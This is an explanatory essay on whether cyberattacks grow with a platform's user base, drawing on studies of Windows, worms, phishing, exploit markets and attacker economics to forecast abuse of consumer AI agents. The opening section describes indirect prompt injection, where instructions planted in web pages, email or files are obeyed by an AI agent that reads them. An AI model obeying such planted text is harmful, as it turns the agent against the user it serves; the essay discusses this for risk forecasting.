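# Do attacks on mass-adopted platforms grow with their user base, and what does that predict for consumer AI agents?

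## What it means for attacks to follow adoption

A platform is a product on which other people's programs or content run, such as an operating system, a web browser or a phone with its app store. Widely used platforms attract crime, and a common view in computer security is that attackers simply go where the users are. If that were a dependable rule, anyone who could forecast how many people will use a new platform could also roughly forecast how much abuse it will face. The rule would be most useful for platforms too new to have their own record of abuse.

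Consumer AI agents are AI systems that act for an ordinary user, for example by browsing, reading mail, buying things or running programs. Their most discussed weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI system that reads the text obeys them. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that the user may not have to type anything. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Such instructions are still rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) confirmed about 15,300 of them in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, and some of those were site owners' attempts to protect their content. A forecaster who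 expects many more people to use agents will want to know how far that figure will rise.

Five older platforms have histories long enough to learn from. The Mac, Apple's line of personal computers, has for most of its history been far less common than Windows PCs. Content management systems such as WordPress and Joomla run websites, and site owners extend them with plugins, which mostly come from outside developers. Mobile app stores, chiefly Apple's App Store and Google Play, supply most phone users' apps, and the stores' owners can refuse or remove what developers submit. Browser extensions are small programs that people add to a browser such as Chrome, and they often have permission to read the pages the user visits. Connected home devices are the routers, cameras and video recorders that people plug in and then rarely think about.

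### Four claims behind one phrase

"Attacks follow users" can mean several things, and four terms help distinguish them. A platform's install base is the number of copies, devices or active users it has at a given time. Its market share is its share of the combined install base of all comparable platforms. Attack volume is the number of attempted attacks on the platform in a period, whether or not they succeed. The compromise rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the install base, which is the risk to each site, device or user.

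One claim is that attackers leave a platform alone while it is small and start attacking it once it is large enough to make learning how it works worthwhile. To confirm this, a researcher would need to find a recognisable point at which attacks begin, and to find it at a similar size on different platforms.

A much weaker claim is that total attacks rise with the number of users. This will be true of almost any platform, since more users means more potential victims, but it doesn't show whether each user is in more danger than before. If attacks double while the install base triples, the average user faces fewer attacks.

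The claim that matters to users and regulators is that attacks rise faster than the number of users. If so, each new user makes the platform slightly more dangerous for the people already on it.

Finally, the claim may be that the larger of two rival platforms draws more than its share of attacks at a given moment, for example 95% of the attacks with 80% of the users. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue something close to this for the internet as a whole in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*. They argue that as users, links and revenue gather around a few hubs, risk moves towards those hubs. The larger platform can draw more than its share even if its attacks do not grow faster than its users over time. An attacker with time to learn only one system will learn the bigger one, and may then keep making the same number of attacks however many users that system gains.

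### The formula

One formula expresses most of this:

attacks = k × N^b

N is the install base. The exponent b, the adoption elasticity, measures how strongly attacks respond to the number of users. The factor k covers everything else, including how easy the platform is to attack, how much a successful attack pays, and how good the defences are. Suppose users grow fourfold and k does not change.

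| b | Attacks | Attacks per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | no change |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | twice as many |

The last column comes from dividing both sides by N, which gives attacks per user = k × N^(b−1). With b below 1 there is safety in numbers, and with b above 1 there is the reverse. (The compromise rate moves in the same way only if the fraction of attempts that succeed holds steady. Better defences can push it down while attack volume soars.)

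A forecaster could tolerate an error in b if the number of users grew only fourfold. But a new platform may grow a hundredfold, and then an exponent of 0.5 gives 10 times as many attacks, while an exponent of 1.5 gives 1,000 times as many. The risk to each user falls to a tenth in the first case and rises tenfold in the second.

The formula also applies to two rival platforms if they have the same k. If one has 80% of the users and the other 20%, the larger gets 67% of the attacks at b = 0.5, 80% at b = 1 and 89% at b = 1.5. It draws more than its share of attacks only when b is above 1. In practice k is rarely the same, because one platform vets its software and the other doesn't, or one has richer users. The claim about timing does not fit the formula, because k × N^b is above zero for any N above zero. The formula would also need a minimum size below which there are no attacks.

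Researchers have used this equation for years to study crime in cities. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, cites an estimate of about 1.16 for serious crime in the United States, which means that a city twice as large has about 2.2 times the crime, or 12% more per person. He also analyzed burglary and theft figures from 12 countries. For theft, b was above 1 in nine of the 11 countries with data, with values from 1.10 to 1.67. The formula with b above 1 was an acceptable fit in only five of those nine countries, however, which makes the theft result less certain. For burglary, he could not rule out proportionality in seven of ten countries; b was above 1 in France and the United Kingdom and below 1 in Canada. Still, theft and burglary have different exponents in much the same places, and there is no obvious reason why password theft and advertising fraud on a phone should share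 one.

Online abuse also has a measured exponent, and its value depends heavily on the choice of N. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) counted phishing sites, the fake pages that collect people's passwords, on the networks of 45,358 hosting providers during 2015. A provider with ten times as many internet addresses had 3.27 times as many phishing sites, which puts b at about 0.5. But addresses are a poor measure of size, because broadband companies hold a great many and use few of them for websites. Address counts alone explained only 22% of the variation in phishing. Adding the number of addresses hosting websites, the number of domains hosted and the percentage of domains on shared servers raised that to 84%. In this fuller model, a provider with ten times as many addresses, website-hosting addresses and domains has about 7.7 times as many phishing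 sites, so the same phishing counts give a b nearer 0.9.

### What to divide by

Jardine (2015), a political scientist, complains in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* that the security industry almost always reports cybercrime as raw counts or year-on-year changes. He compares a hypothetical town of 1,000 people and 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 people and 1,000 violent crimes. The city has a hundred times the people but only ten times the crime, so each resident faces a tenth of the risk. (In this example, b is 0.5.) He then divided the industry's counts for 2008 to 2014 by various measures of the internet's size. New software vulnerabilities rose 18% in raw numbers but fell 37% per internet user. The number of computers that criminals had hijacked for remote use fell 80% in raw numbers and 89% per user.

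Geer (2015), in *The Denominator*, agreed that it makes no sense to discuss the amount of mayhem without the amount of opportunity for it. The principle is sound, but some of Jardine's divisors are doubtful. A flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who runs it, no matter how many other people are online. Jardine concedes that the number of programs in use would have been the right divisor for vulnerabilities, but that nobody knows that number.

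His figures for web-based attacks went the other way. The antivirus company Kaspersky recorded 23.7 million in 2008 and 1.43 billion in 2014, a rise of 5,950%, or 3,131% per user, while the number of internet users grew only 1.9-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an exponent of about 6.5, which would mean that doubling the number of internet users multiplies attacks by 90. That exponent isn't credible, because criminals' tools and a company's detection methods can change a great deal in six years, and the calculation attributes the whole increase to user growth. The same problem arises with the history of any single platform, because its user numbers also tend to rise over time.

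### What gets counted

In *Mind the denominator*, Jardine (2018) added sensor density to the factors that attack counts need to be corrected for. A security company can only count the attacks that its own products detect. If attacks grow in proportion to users (b = 1), users grow fourfold, and the company triples the share of machines running its software over the same period, it will record 12 times as many attacks and b will appear to be 1.8. A reader who has only the published totals cannot detect this error.

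Attack statistics also depend on what is counted as one attack. Malware counts usually count distinct files, and criminals alter their files automatically to get past antivirus software, so a single program sent to a thousand people may be counted once or a thousand times. Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, describe a gang that uses 50 stolen cards to buy 1,000 fraudulent domains from a dozen registrars, puts its pages on them, moves money out of 100 accounts and causes a loss in six cases. That could be counted as 1,000 crimes, 50, 12, 100 or 6. In their experience, people picked the number that suited them. Banks published the smallest money figure, their actual losses, next to a large and growing number of "attacks", while security companies published ever larger counts of domains and web addresses.

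Their own early work had gone wrong for a related reason. They had measured how long phishing sites stayed up, and people at the companies that remove such sites thought the times were much too long. When they looked again, sites that the responsible company knew about lasted 13 hours on average, while sites that only a competitor had spotted lasted 112 hours. Each company's records were accurate but covered only the sites it knew about.

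Detection counts also include attacks that harmed no one, such as a malicious page that antivirus software blocked, and some detections involve no attack. When Google scanned an archive of public web pages for planted instructions aimed at AI systems, false positives overwhelmed the early results, and many came from research papers and security articles about the technique. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) does report a proportion, with long malicious prompts making up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May, but the total covers only traffic the company sees, so a change in its customers would shift the result.

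The most thorough check of this kind covers denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compares 24 industry reports and analyses ten academic and commercial data sets running from 2019 to mid-2023. It covers both direct floods and reflected ones, where the attacker forges the victim's address on small requests to other people's servers, which then send large replies to the victim. The sources mostly agreed that direct floods had increased. Five industry reports showed a rise and none a fall, and four of the five data sets showed growth, although Akamai, which filters such traffic for its customers, saw a slight decline. For reflected floods, two reports showed a rise and three a fall.

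Individual records matched far less well. Four academic observatories logged 28.5 million targets, counting each internet address once per day, and only 0.55% of those appeared in all four. That figure overstates the disagreement, because two of the observatories can detect only reflected floods and the other two only certain direct ones. But the two that detect reflected floods, which both use decoy servers, shared only a little over half of their targets. Of the two that detect direct floods, one monitors 22 times as many addresses as the other and recorded about six times as many targets. Netscout, a commercial protection company, could confirm between 2% and 6% of what each academic observatory had recorded, partly because it leaves out milder attacks.

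Hiesgen and colleagues write that readers of the industry reports cannot judge whether attacks are growing in proportion to the user base, because none of the reports compare their attack counts with overall traffic. Some reports chose whichever numbers suggested an increase. The academic comparison has the same problem, because its weekly series don't adjust for growth in traffic, customers or coverage.

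An exponent calculated from vendors' annual totals may therefore reflect changes in the vendors' sensor coverage as much as changes in attacks. Two other kinds of evidence are more reliable. One is a comparison of a large platform and a small one by the same observer over the same period, so that changes in the observer's reach affect both. The other is a direct check of a sample of sites, apps or devices to see how many are compromised, which gives a compromise rate without relying on counts of attempts.

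### Base rates and reference classes

Without a dependable exponent, a forecaster can still start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing those cases, called the reference class. Suppose the question is whether thefts of bicycles from locked garages rise faster than population as cities get larger. Taking a bicycle is theft and breaking into a garage is burglary, so either could reasonably serve as the reference class. Across Oliveira's countries, the forecast would start at nine in 11 (82%) using theft and two in ten (20%) using burglary.

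AI agents raise the same difficulty. An agent that loads add-on packages is much like a browser with extensions, but an agent that reads strangers' messages and acts on them has no close match among the five older platforms. The available cases are also biased, because researchers write about platforms that criminals attacked and publish few papers on products that reached millions of people without much trouble. A forecaster who finds large platforms only through the security literature will therefore overestimate the share that suffered serious abuse.

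## The view that attackers go where the users are

The best-known argument that attackers follow users dates from when almost every personal computer ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, meaning that most users run the same software and so share its flaws. The seven authors, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

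Geer and colleagues worried most about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm can only spread to machines that have the flaw it exploits. Suppose each infected machine tries two others before someone cleans it up. If 94% of machines run the vulnerable system, each infection leads to 1.88 more on average and the worm spreads. If only 40% do, each infection leads to 0.8 more and the worm dies out. Geer and colleagues pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms that spread quickly through Windows machines because their makers could safely assume the next computer ran the same software.

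Spare computers don't protect against this, because they have the same flaw. The report therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. In the example above, the worm stops growing at exactly 50%. But a worm that tries hundreds of machines from each victim would still find nearly all the vulnerable ones, so the cap would only halve the damage.

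The same reasoning applies to attackers who don't write worms. An exploit, a working method for using a flaw, takes about as much work to develop whether the flaw affects a thousand people or a hundred million, but its value rises with the number of people it can reach.

Geer and colleagues went further and argued that risk to governments and critical infrastructure was growing "faster than linear", meaning faster than the number of computers. In the formula, this means b is above 1. They relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its users, because the number of possible connections grows that way. If hostile messages were a fixed fraction of all possible connections, b would be 2, and a platform with ten times the users would have a hundred times the attacks. They admitted that such laws were probably imprecise, and they gave no attack counts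 to support this one. The number of possible connections is also a poor guide to the number of real ones, since nobody writes to everyone they could.

Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, did appeal to attack data, writing that Microsoft's near-monopoly "draws a near-monopoly of the attacks". That observation fits several values of b. If all other systems count as one rival, a platform with 94% of users gets 94% of attacks at b = 1 and 98% at b = 1.5, and attack counts are rarely good enough to distinguish the two. Dave Aucsmith, replying in the same article, objected that diversity costs money, which is why an airline buys few types of aircraft even though one design defect could then ground its whole fleet. His objection concerns the remedy and does not address the claim about attackers.

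### Attackers who don't care whom they hit

Collins, Gates and Kataria (2006) made this idea testable in *A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits*. Unlike a targeted attacker, who wants one particular victim, an opportunistic attacker wants as many computers as possible and cares only whether each one is vulnerable. An opportunistic attacker should therefore build attacks for the service with the most users.

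The authors could not test this on operating systems, because Windows had both the most users and, in their view, poor security, and nobody could separate the two effects. They chose file-sharing networks, where people swapped music and films, because one simple trick worked on all of them. A worm copied itself into a user's shared folder under an attractive name, such as that of a new game, and other people downloaded it. Since the attack was about equally difficult on every network, any difference in the number of worms should reflect the number of users.

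The study matched user numbers for five networks with worm descriptions that the antivirus company Symantec published from January 2003 to December 2005. The data covered 144 worms and 286 variants (versions of a worm, including the original). Of the worms, 78 could spread on several networks and 62 only on FastTrack, the network that the program Kazaa used. Three were specific to eDonkey, one to Gnutella, and none to Filetopia or MP2P.

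The number of users did not predict new worms or variants. Market share predicted only variants, with each additional percentage point of share associated with about 0.63 of a percentage point more of the variants. For new worms, the estimate was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.44, so there may easily be no effect. Collins and colleagues conclude that people who modify worms pick the ones that reach more users. This is plausible because modifying a working worm takes far less effort than writing one, so people who modify worms are freer to choose by number of users.

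Even the result for variants is weaker than the paper's table suggests. The estimate is 0.63 with a standard error of 0.29, so chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 3% of the time, not under 1% as the table indicates. If attacks were proportional to users, a network that gained one point of share would gain one point of the variants, which is more than 0.63. But the margin of error runs from about 0.06 to 1.2, so the data can't rule out proportionality, and they don't show b above 1. FastTrack drew more worms and variants than its share would suggest and eDonkey fewer, perhaps because FastTrack was more popular in the United States. The paper concludes that no single model fits even these five networks.

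### Threat, vulnerability and impact

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) treat risk as the product of threat (the chance that someone attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the damage it does). They argue that concentration tends to increase all three for the biggest platforms. On threat, they argue that malware writers targeted Windows because so many people used it, which spared people on Macs and Linux.

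Their evidence on impact is more concrete. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the right server for a web name, disrupted 69 internet companies at once, including Netflix and Twitter. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, hit some 200,000 devices in over a hundred countries in one weekend through a single Windows flaw. They also cite a median cost of $77,200 for an incident confined to one organisation and $999,500 for one that spreads to others. The cost is 13 times as high, while about eight further organisations were affected for each one where the trouble started. They say they chose their cases for the richness of the data, so the cases show that the mechanism can operate but not that it usually does.

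On vulnerability, their argument is arithmetic. Even a very good defence fails eventually if enough people attack it.

| Chance of stopping each attack | Attacks until the chance of having stopped them all falls below 1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

This treats attacks as independent, but ten thousand emails carrying the same malicious file are not, because a filter that catches one will generally catch the rest. The table also gives the odds that a platform suffers at least one breach, whereas a user wants to know the odds that a breach reaches them.

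The main objection to this view is that large companies can also defend better, and its proponents concede much of it. An email provider with a huge user base can use one person's spam report to protect everyone else. An antivirus company with more customers spots new malware sooner. In reply, proponents cite data from 300 enterprises in which large firms took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to patch half of their unexploited vulnerabilities. But those firms were installing other companies' patches, so the figure is weak evidence about how quickly a dominant software maker writes its own.

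In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) measured how long browser makers took to patch 586 flaws that researchers reported between 2007 and 2016. Patches took 100 days on average, and came about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. Jo argues that because browsers are free, their makers compete on quality, and that with fewer rivals each maker can win more users by investing in security.

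That advantage shrank or reversed for a vendor with more than 40% or 50% of the market, presumably because many of its users would stay whatever it did. This part of the result is less certain because it is statistically significant in only one of Jo's two kinds of regression. Jo's conclusion that dominant vendors patch more slowly is also too broad. With seven browsers on the market, about the average for the period, both regressions imply that a dominant vendor patched at least as fast as the others. They imply slower patching by dominant vendors only when there are fewer rivals.

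The study can't settle the objection, because it measures patching speed and has no data on attacks. It also mostly covers Microsoft, since 441 of the 586 flaws were in Internet Explorer. And a fast patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft's fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited was two months old when the outbreak began, and its fix for the flaw Slammer exploited was six months old when that worm spread.

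### Letting users choose their platform

If better security attracts users and users attract hackers, a platform's size and security have to be studied together. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models users choosing between two platforms while hackers choose which one to attack. Adam O'Donnell's earlier model of when malware would reach the Mac took market share as given.

Platform 1 has a share s of users and stops an attack with probability p, while platform 2 stops an attack with probability q.

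- A hacker who attacks platform 1 succeeds with probability 1 − p and gains in proportion to its share, so the payoff is (1 − p)s. This only materialises if users are on platform 1, and the fraction who are is again s. The expected return is therefore (1 − p)s².
- By the same steps, attacking platform 2 returns (1 − q)(1 − s)².
- If one return were higher, hackers would switch. The market settles when the two are equal, which gives s/(1 − s) = √[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

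A platform's relative share (its share divided by its rival's) thus equals the square root of the ratio of the rival's vulnerability to its own, because share enters the hacker's return twice.

Suppose platform 1 stops 60% of attacks and platform 2 stops 40%. Platform 2 is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as vulnerable. The square root of that ratio is about 1.22, and platform 1 ends up with 55% of the users and 92% of the hackers. If every hacker makes the same number of attempts, each of platform 1's users faces nine times as many attacks as each of platform 2's users, and six times as many successful ones, despite platform 1's better defences.

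The 92% comes from the users' choices, not from hackers preferring the larger platform, since at this point hackers earn the same on either. Users gain from being where other users are, and would all move to platform 1 unless attacks there were bad enough to offset that gain. Improving security can therefore increase the number of successful attacks per user. If platform 1 had stopped only 50% of attacks, it would have had 52% of the users and 67% of the hackers. Raising the figure to 60% brings in a few more users and many more hackers, and successful attacks per user rise by about 4%.

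Arce treats this as a reason why leading platforms must keep spending on security. But the model only works while the larger platform has less than about 59% of users. The market stays split only if users prefer the smaller platform when every hacker is attacking the larger one, and under the square-root rule they stop doing so above that share. Arce's figures for 2016 give Windows 91% of personal computers and the Mac 7.5%, far outside that range.

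### Letting platforms choose their defences

Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, rebuilds the game so that the platforms act too. (A network externality is a benefit that each user gets from the presence of other users.) The assumptions are these:

- Two platforms each decide how intensively to monitor for attacks, and monitoring costs money.
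- Users benefit in proportion to their platform's share, and lose the whole benefit if a hacker breaches it.
- Hackers pay a cost to attack. They win a fixed sum if the platform isn't monitoring and lose the same sum if it is.
- Hackers get nothing from attacking a platform that users haven't chosen. Otherwise market share plays no part in their payoffs.

Arce works out how an increase in one party's activity changes the other parties' incentives, rather than solving for an equilibrium. More monitoring attracts users and deters hackers. More hackers drive users away and give the platform a reason to monitor more. When one platform monitors more, so does the other. More users also justify more monitoring if enough hackers are attacking or the loss from a breach is large enough compared with the cost.

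In the model, a platform that gains users can attract hackers or drive them away, depending on whether an attack makes money on average. Suppose a successful attack wins $100 on either platform, a failed one loses $100, and each attempt costs $10. If the platforms monitor 30% of the time, an attack earns $30 on average, and gaining users attracts hackers. If they monitor 50% of the time, an attack loses $10 on average, and gaining users drives hackers away. The effect reverses at 45%, where an attack breaks even.

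Arce turns to published studies to decide between the two cases. He calls the pull of a larger user base the Sutton Effect, after Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks "because that's where the money is". He writes that he could find no evidence against the effect. In his abstract, he states that targeting increases with market share whatever the defences, but he bases this conclusion on the studies he cites, not on his proof.

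Most of those studies find that criminals attack large or well-known firms more often than small ones. But this finding is about attacks per firm, so each customer of a large firm could still face less risk, as in Jardine's comparison of a town and a city. The file-sharing results, which show no detectable effect of user numbers or market share on new worms, should also be considered.

Arce also applies the model to AI. He expects AI to make both attacking and monitoring cheaper, which would increase both, but he can't determine with his method which side gains. He lists indirect prompt injection among the new ways for attackers to get in, but his model doesn't include it.

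### What the view predicts

None of these authors estimates b, but their reasoning implies a range. Suppose each attack campaign against a platform tries every user, so the number of attempts per year is campaigns times users. If the number of campaigns stays the same as the platform grows, b is 1 and each user faces a constant number of attempts. On this view, though, the number of campaigns also grows, because a larger audience makes more exploits worth their fixed cost. If campaigns doubled whenever users did, b would be 2, as in Metcalfe's law. The view therefore implies that b is above 1 and perhaps as high as 2. With b = 2, four times as many users would bring 16 times the attacks, or four times as many per user.

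The claim about growth over time assumes that larger rewards attract new attackers or lead existing ones to work harder. In both of Arce's models, the number of hackers is fixed, and they can only move from one platform to the other. If both platforms doubled in size and each hacker made as many attempts as before, the attempts per user would halve. The models therefore support the claim about rivals at a given moment much better than the claim about growth over time. They also leave out most of the factors central to the competing view, such as the profit from other kinds of crime.

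The compromise rate also depends on defence. At b = 1.5, a fourfold rise in users doubles the attempts on each of them, so the vendor has to halve the fraction that succeed to keep each user's risk constant. Geer and his co-authors doubt that defences will keep up, because popular software grows more complex, users are slow to install patches, and a single missed flaw exposes everyone. They expect the risk to each user to rise with adoption and much of the harm to come in occasional outbreaks on the scale of WannaCry, so a platform could look safe for years before one happens.

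## The view that profit and ease of entry matter more than numbers

Close to two billion people were online in 2010, and many ignored basic security advice, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why. Most ordinary users would have lost money long ago if attackers always found and used the weakest point in a defence, as security experts often assume.

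They answer that someone who attacks a million people has to make money on average across all of them. A criminal who knows your dog's name might occasionally use it to get into your bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. So plenty of careless habits do little harm, because nobody can exploit them at a profit.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that there are too few criminals to attack every user. Even if there were two million, each would have to cover a thousand users. On this view, a platform's user count measures how many people an attacker could target, but not whether attacking them would be profitable.

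### The attacker's profit

A short formula captures the argument:

profit = N × p × v − F − N × c

- N is the number of users the attack reaches.
- p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- v is what the attacker earns from each success.
- F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, such as writing or buying an exploit.
- c is the cost of each attempt.

Each attempt earns pv on average and costs c, so the attack pays only if N is greater than F / (pv − c). If pv is less than c, it never pays.

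Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to develop, each attempt costs one cent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each success is worth $50. The average attempt brings in five cents, or four after its cost, so the attacker needs 500,000 users to break even.

| Users reached | Attempts that succeed | Value of a success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | −$12,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0 |
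| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $20,000 |
| 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $60,000 |
| 2 million | 1 in 2,000 | $50 | $10,000 |
| 2 million | 1 in 5,000 | $50 | −$20,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $150 | $8,000 |

If the platform doubles from one to two million users while its owner halves the success rate, the attacker's profit falls from $20,000 to $10,000. At one success in 5,000 attempts, each attempt only covers its own cost, so no number of users would let the attacker recover the $20,000 fixed cost. A platform of 200,000 people becomes worth attacking if each victim yields $150, perhaps because many of them hold cryptocurrency.

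These numbers are invented, and the formula only slightly favours p and v over N. N and p multiply each other, so when attempts are cheap, doubling N has almost the same effect as doubling p. It helps slightly less because the attacker has to pay for more attempts. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that profit and ease of entry matter more than numbers. For that to be true, the success rate, the takings and the costs would have to differ more between platforms, or change faster, than the number of users does.

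### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost. Phishing emails and worms are scalable, so c, the cost of attacking each additional person, is close to zero. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (June 2010) reported his advice to attackers who use scalable attacks: "you attack everyone as often as possible." Attacks that need work on each victim, such as researching a person's employer before writing to them, aren't scalable, because their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

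Attackers who use the expensive kind of attack need victims worth much more than average. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. An attacker looking for wealth would ignore everyone else, however weak their security.

Many frauds are cheap to start but expensive to continue. Sending a million emails offering a share of a West African fortune costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply eventually back out. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analysed how this affects the scammer's income. The important quantity is the density of profitable targets, the fraction of people who would yield money if attacked.

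In his example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and 10% of people are profitable targets. Attacking everyone would break even, because each success would come with nine failures. So the attacker ranks people by how likely they seem to be profitable. If a profitable target outranks an unprofitable one 90% of the time, the best strategy attacks 82% of the profitable targets and 18% of everyone else.

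If the density of profitable targets falls from 10% to 1%, losses from failed attacks would exceed the gains unless the attacker became much more selective. The best strategy then reaches only 34% of the profitable targets and 1.3% of the others. Victims fall 24-fold, from 8.2% of the population to 0.34%, because there are ten times fewer profitable targets and the attacker reaches a smaller fraction of them. The attacker's profit falls about 32-fold.

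This is also why the scammers mention Nigeria. An absurd story puts off sceptical people, who would have wasted the scammer's time.

So a growing platform can become less attractive to this kind of criminal. Suppose its user base grows tenfold, but none of the new users is worth attacking. The density of users worth attacking falls from 10% to 1%, and the number of victims drops by more than half.

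### Turning access into money

Breaking into an account doesn't pay by itself. According to Herley, banks reverse the fraudulent transfers they discover, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. In his account, stolen passwords are plentiful, and the supply of mules limits the business. Even full control of a computer in a rich country sold for only 10 to 18 cents, at $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines.

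Those prices date from before ransomware became as common as it is now. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) attributes ransomware's popularity partly to the high profit from each victim and partly to the ready-made tools for collecting it. A new way to make money from victims can raise v many times over even if the platform gains no users.

### Attackers who put off new work

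The fixed cost F may also explain why criminals use so few of the flaws they know about. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from an attacker who already has a working exploit. Each month more people install the patch for it, so it reaches fewer machines, but keeping it running costs almost nothing. A new exploit has a large upfront cost, and it only adds income from machines that the old one can't reach. The sensible choice is to wait until the old exploit no longer earns enough. They calculate the best waiting time T as:

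T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, and M is the number of machines that only the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which people patch, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when C is higher and less time when M is larger. If a million people join a platform and install a version the attacker can already break into, M doesn't change. In this model, that kind of growth brings more of the same attacks but gives attackers no reason to write new ones.

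They tested the model on data from Symantec, which had recorded attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. The data set has about 2.3 million entries, each pairing an attack with a later one on similar machines.

The model predicted that mass attackers would use only one flaw in each version of a program. In all four kinds of software, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one. The model also implies that a new flaw in a different version should be more common than a new flaw in the same version. This held for browser plugins, while the two were nearly tied for server software and neither occurred for office programs. Internet Explorer showed the opposite, but only because of a single pair of flaws, and the exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other. The paper argues that this is consistent with the model because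 the second exploit took almost no extra work. That is reasonable, although the explanation came after the result was known.

They also predicted that attackers would mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit. The evidence for this is indirect, because the regression doesn't measure whether attackers pick easy flaws more often than hard ones. New attacks on easy flaws reached 20% to 38% fewer machines than new attacks on harder ones, depending on the version of the analysis. They read this as a sign that a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost.

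The best-supported prediction was that attackers would be slow to adopt new exploits. It took about 800 days for a machine to become more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old attack. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The study doesn't show that costs matter more than numbers, because it couldn't measure how many machines had each flaw or how much each machine earned. It used the severity of the flaw as a stand-in. Elapsed time, difficulty and severity together explain less than 2% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Adding details about the users, such as their region and how often they came under attack, raises that to 13%. Another possible explanation is that the few people with the skill to write exploits are busy, but the study argues this is unlikely because many competing sellers offer exploits.

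### A few flaws and a market for them

Mass attackers concentrate on very few flaws. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi (2015) counted 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws in Symantec's records from July 2009 to December 2012.

| Software | Flaws attacked | Attacks (millions) | Share of attacks on the top 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 96.5% |
| Office and email programs | 146 | 3.2 | 98.3% |
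| Browsers | 55 | 0.55 | 91.3% |
| Browser plugins | 86 | 24.8 | 31% |

Plugins such as Flash and Acrobat Reader are the exception, which Allodi traces to Java flaws from before 2009.

The table also shows that plugins drew 45 times as many attacks as browsers, both recorded by one company over the same period. This may be because the same plugin often ran in several browsers, so one exploit for it could reach people whichever browser they used. If so, the gap supports the view that the number of users matters, even though browsers as a whole must have at least as many users as their plugins.

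Most mass attackers buy or rent their exploits, so the price of an exploit is a real-world measure of F. Allodi spent years inside a Russian-language criminal market that he calls RuMarket. He first joined in 2011, when anyone could register under a false name. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the administrators removed inactive members and began to vet newcomers. Allodi needed more than six months of activity in related forums to build the reputation to get back in.

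Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, identified 89 exploits for 57 flaws, sold in 38 packages between 2010 and 2017. Exploits were priced from $150 to $8,000. Sellers were getting faster at offering exploits for selected flaws once those flaws were published, but Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, reports that a new exploit took a median of six months to replace an old one for the same software. He then compared the market with Symantec's records of mass attacks. As a rule of thumb, the odds of finding an exploit in mass attacks halved when its price doubled, and doubled when discussion of it on the market doubled.

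These are correlations from 57 flaws on one market, and people may discuss an exploit more because it is already widely used. Still, a market like this lowers the cost of entry. In the example above, the attacker needed 500,000 users to recover $20,000. At $3,000, the median price of a standalone exploit on RuMarket, 75,000 users would be enough. The median price of renting an exploit kit (a web server that attacks visitors automatically) for three weeks was $400, which would reduce the number to 10,000.

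Allodi and Etalle (2017) note in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* that sellers update exploit kits when the exploits stop working well across the whole population of targets. A single company that patches early doesn't affect when sellers update, but a platform owner who can patch everyone at once might.

### How much defence can offset

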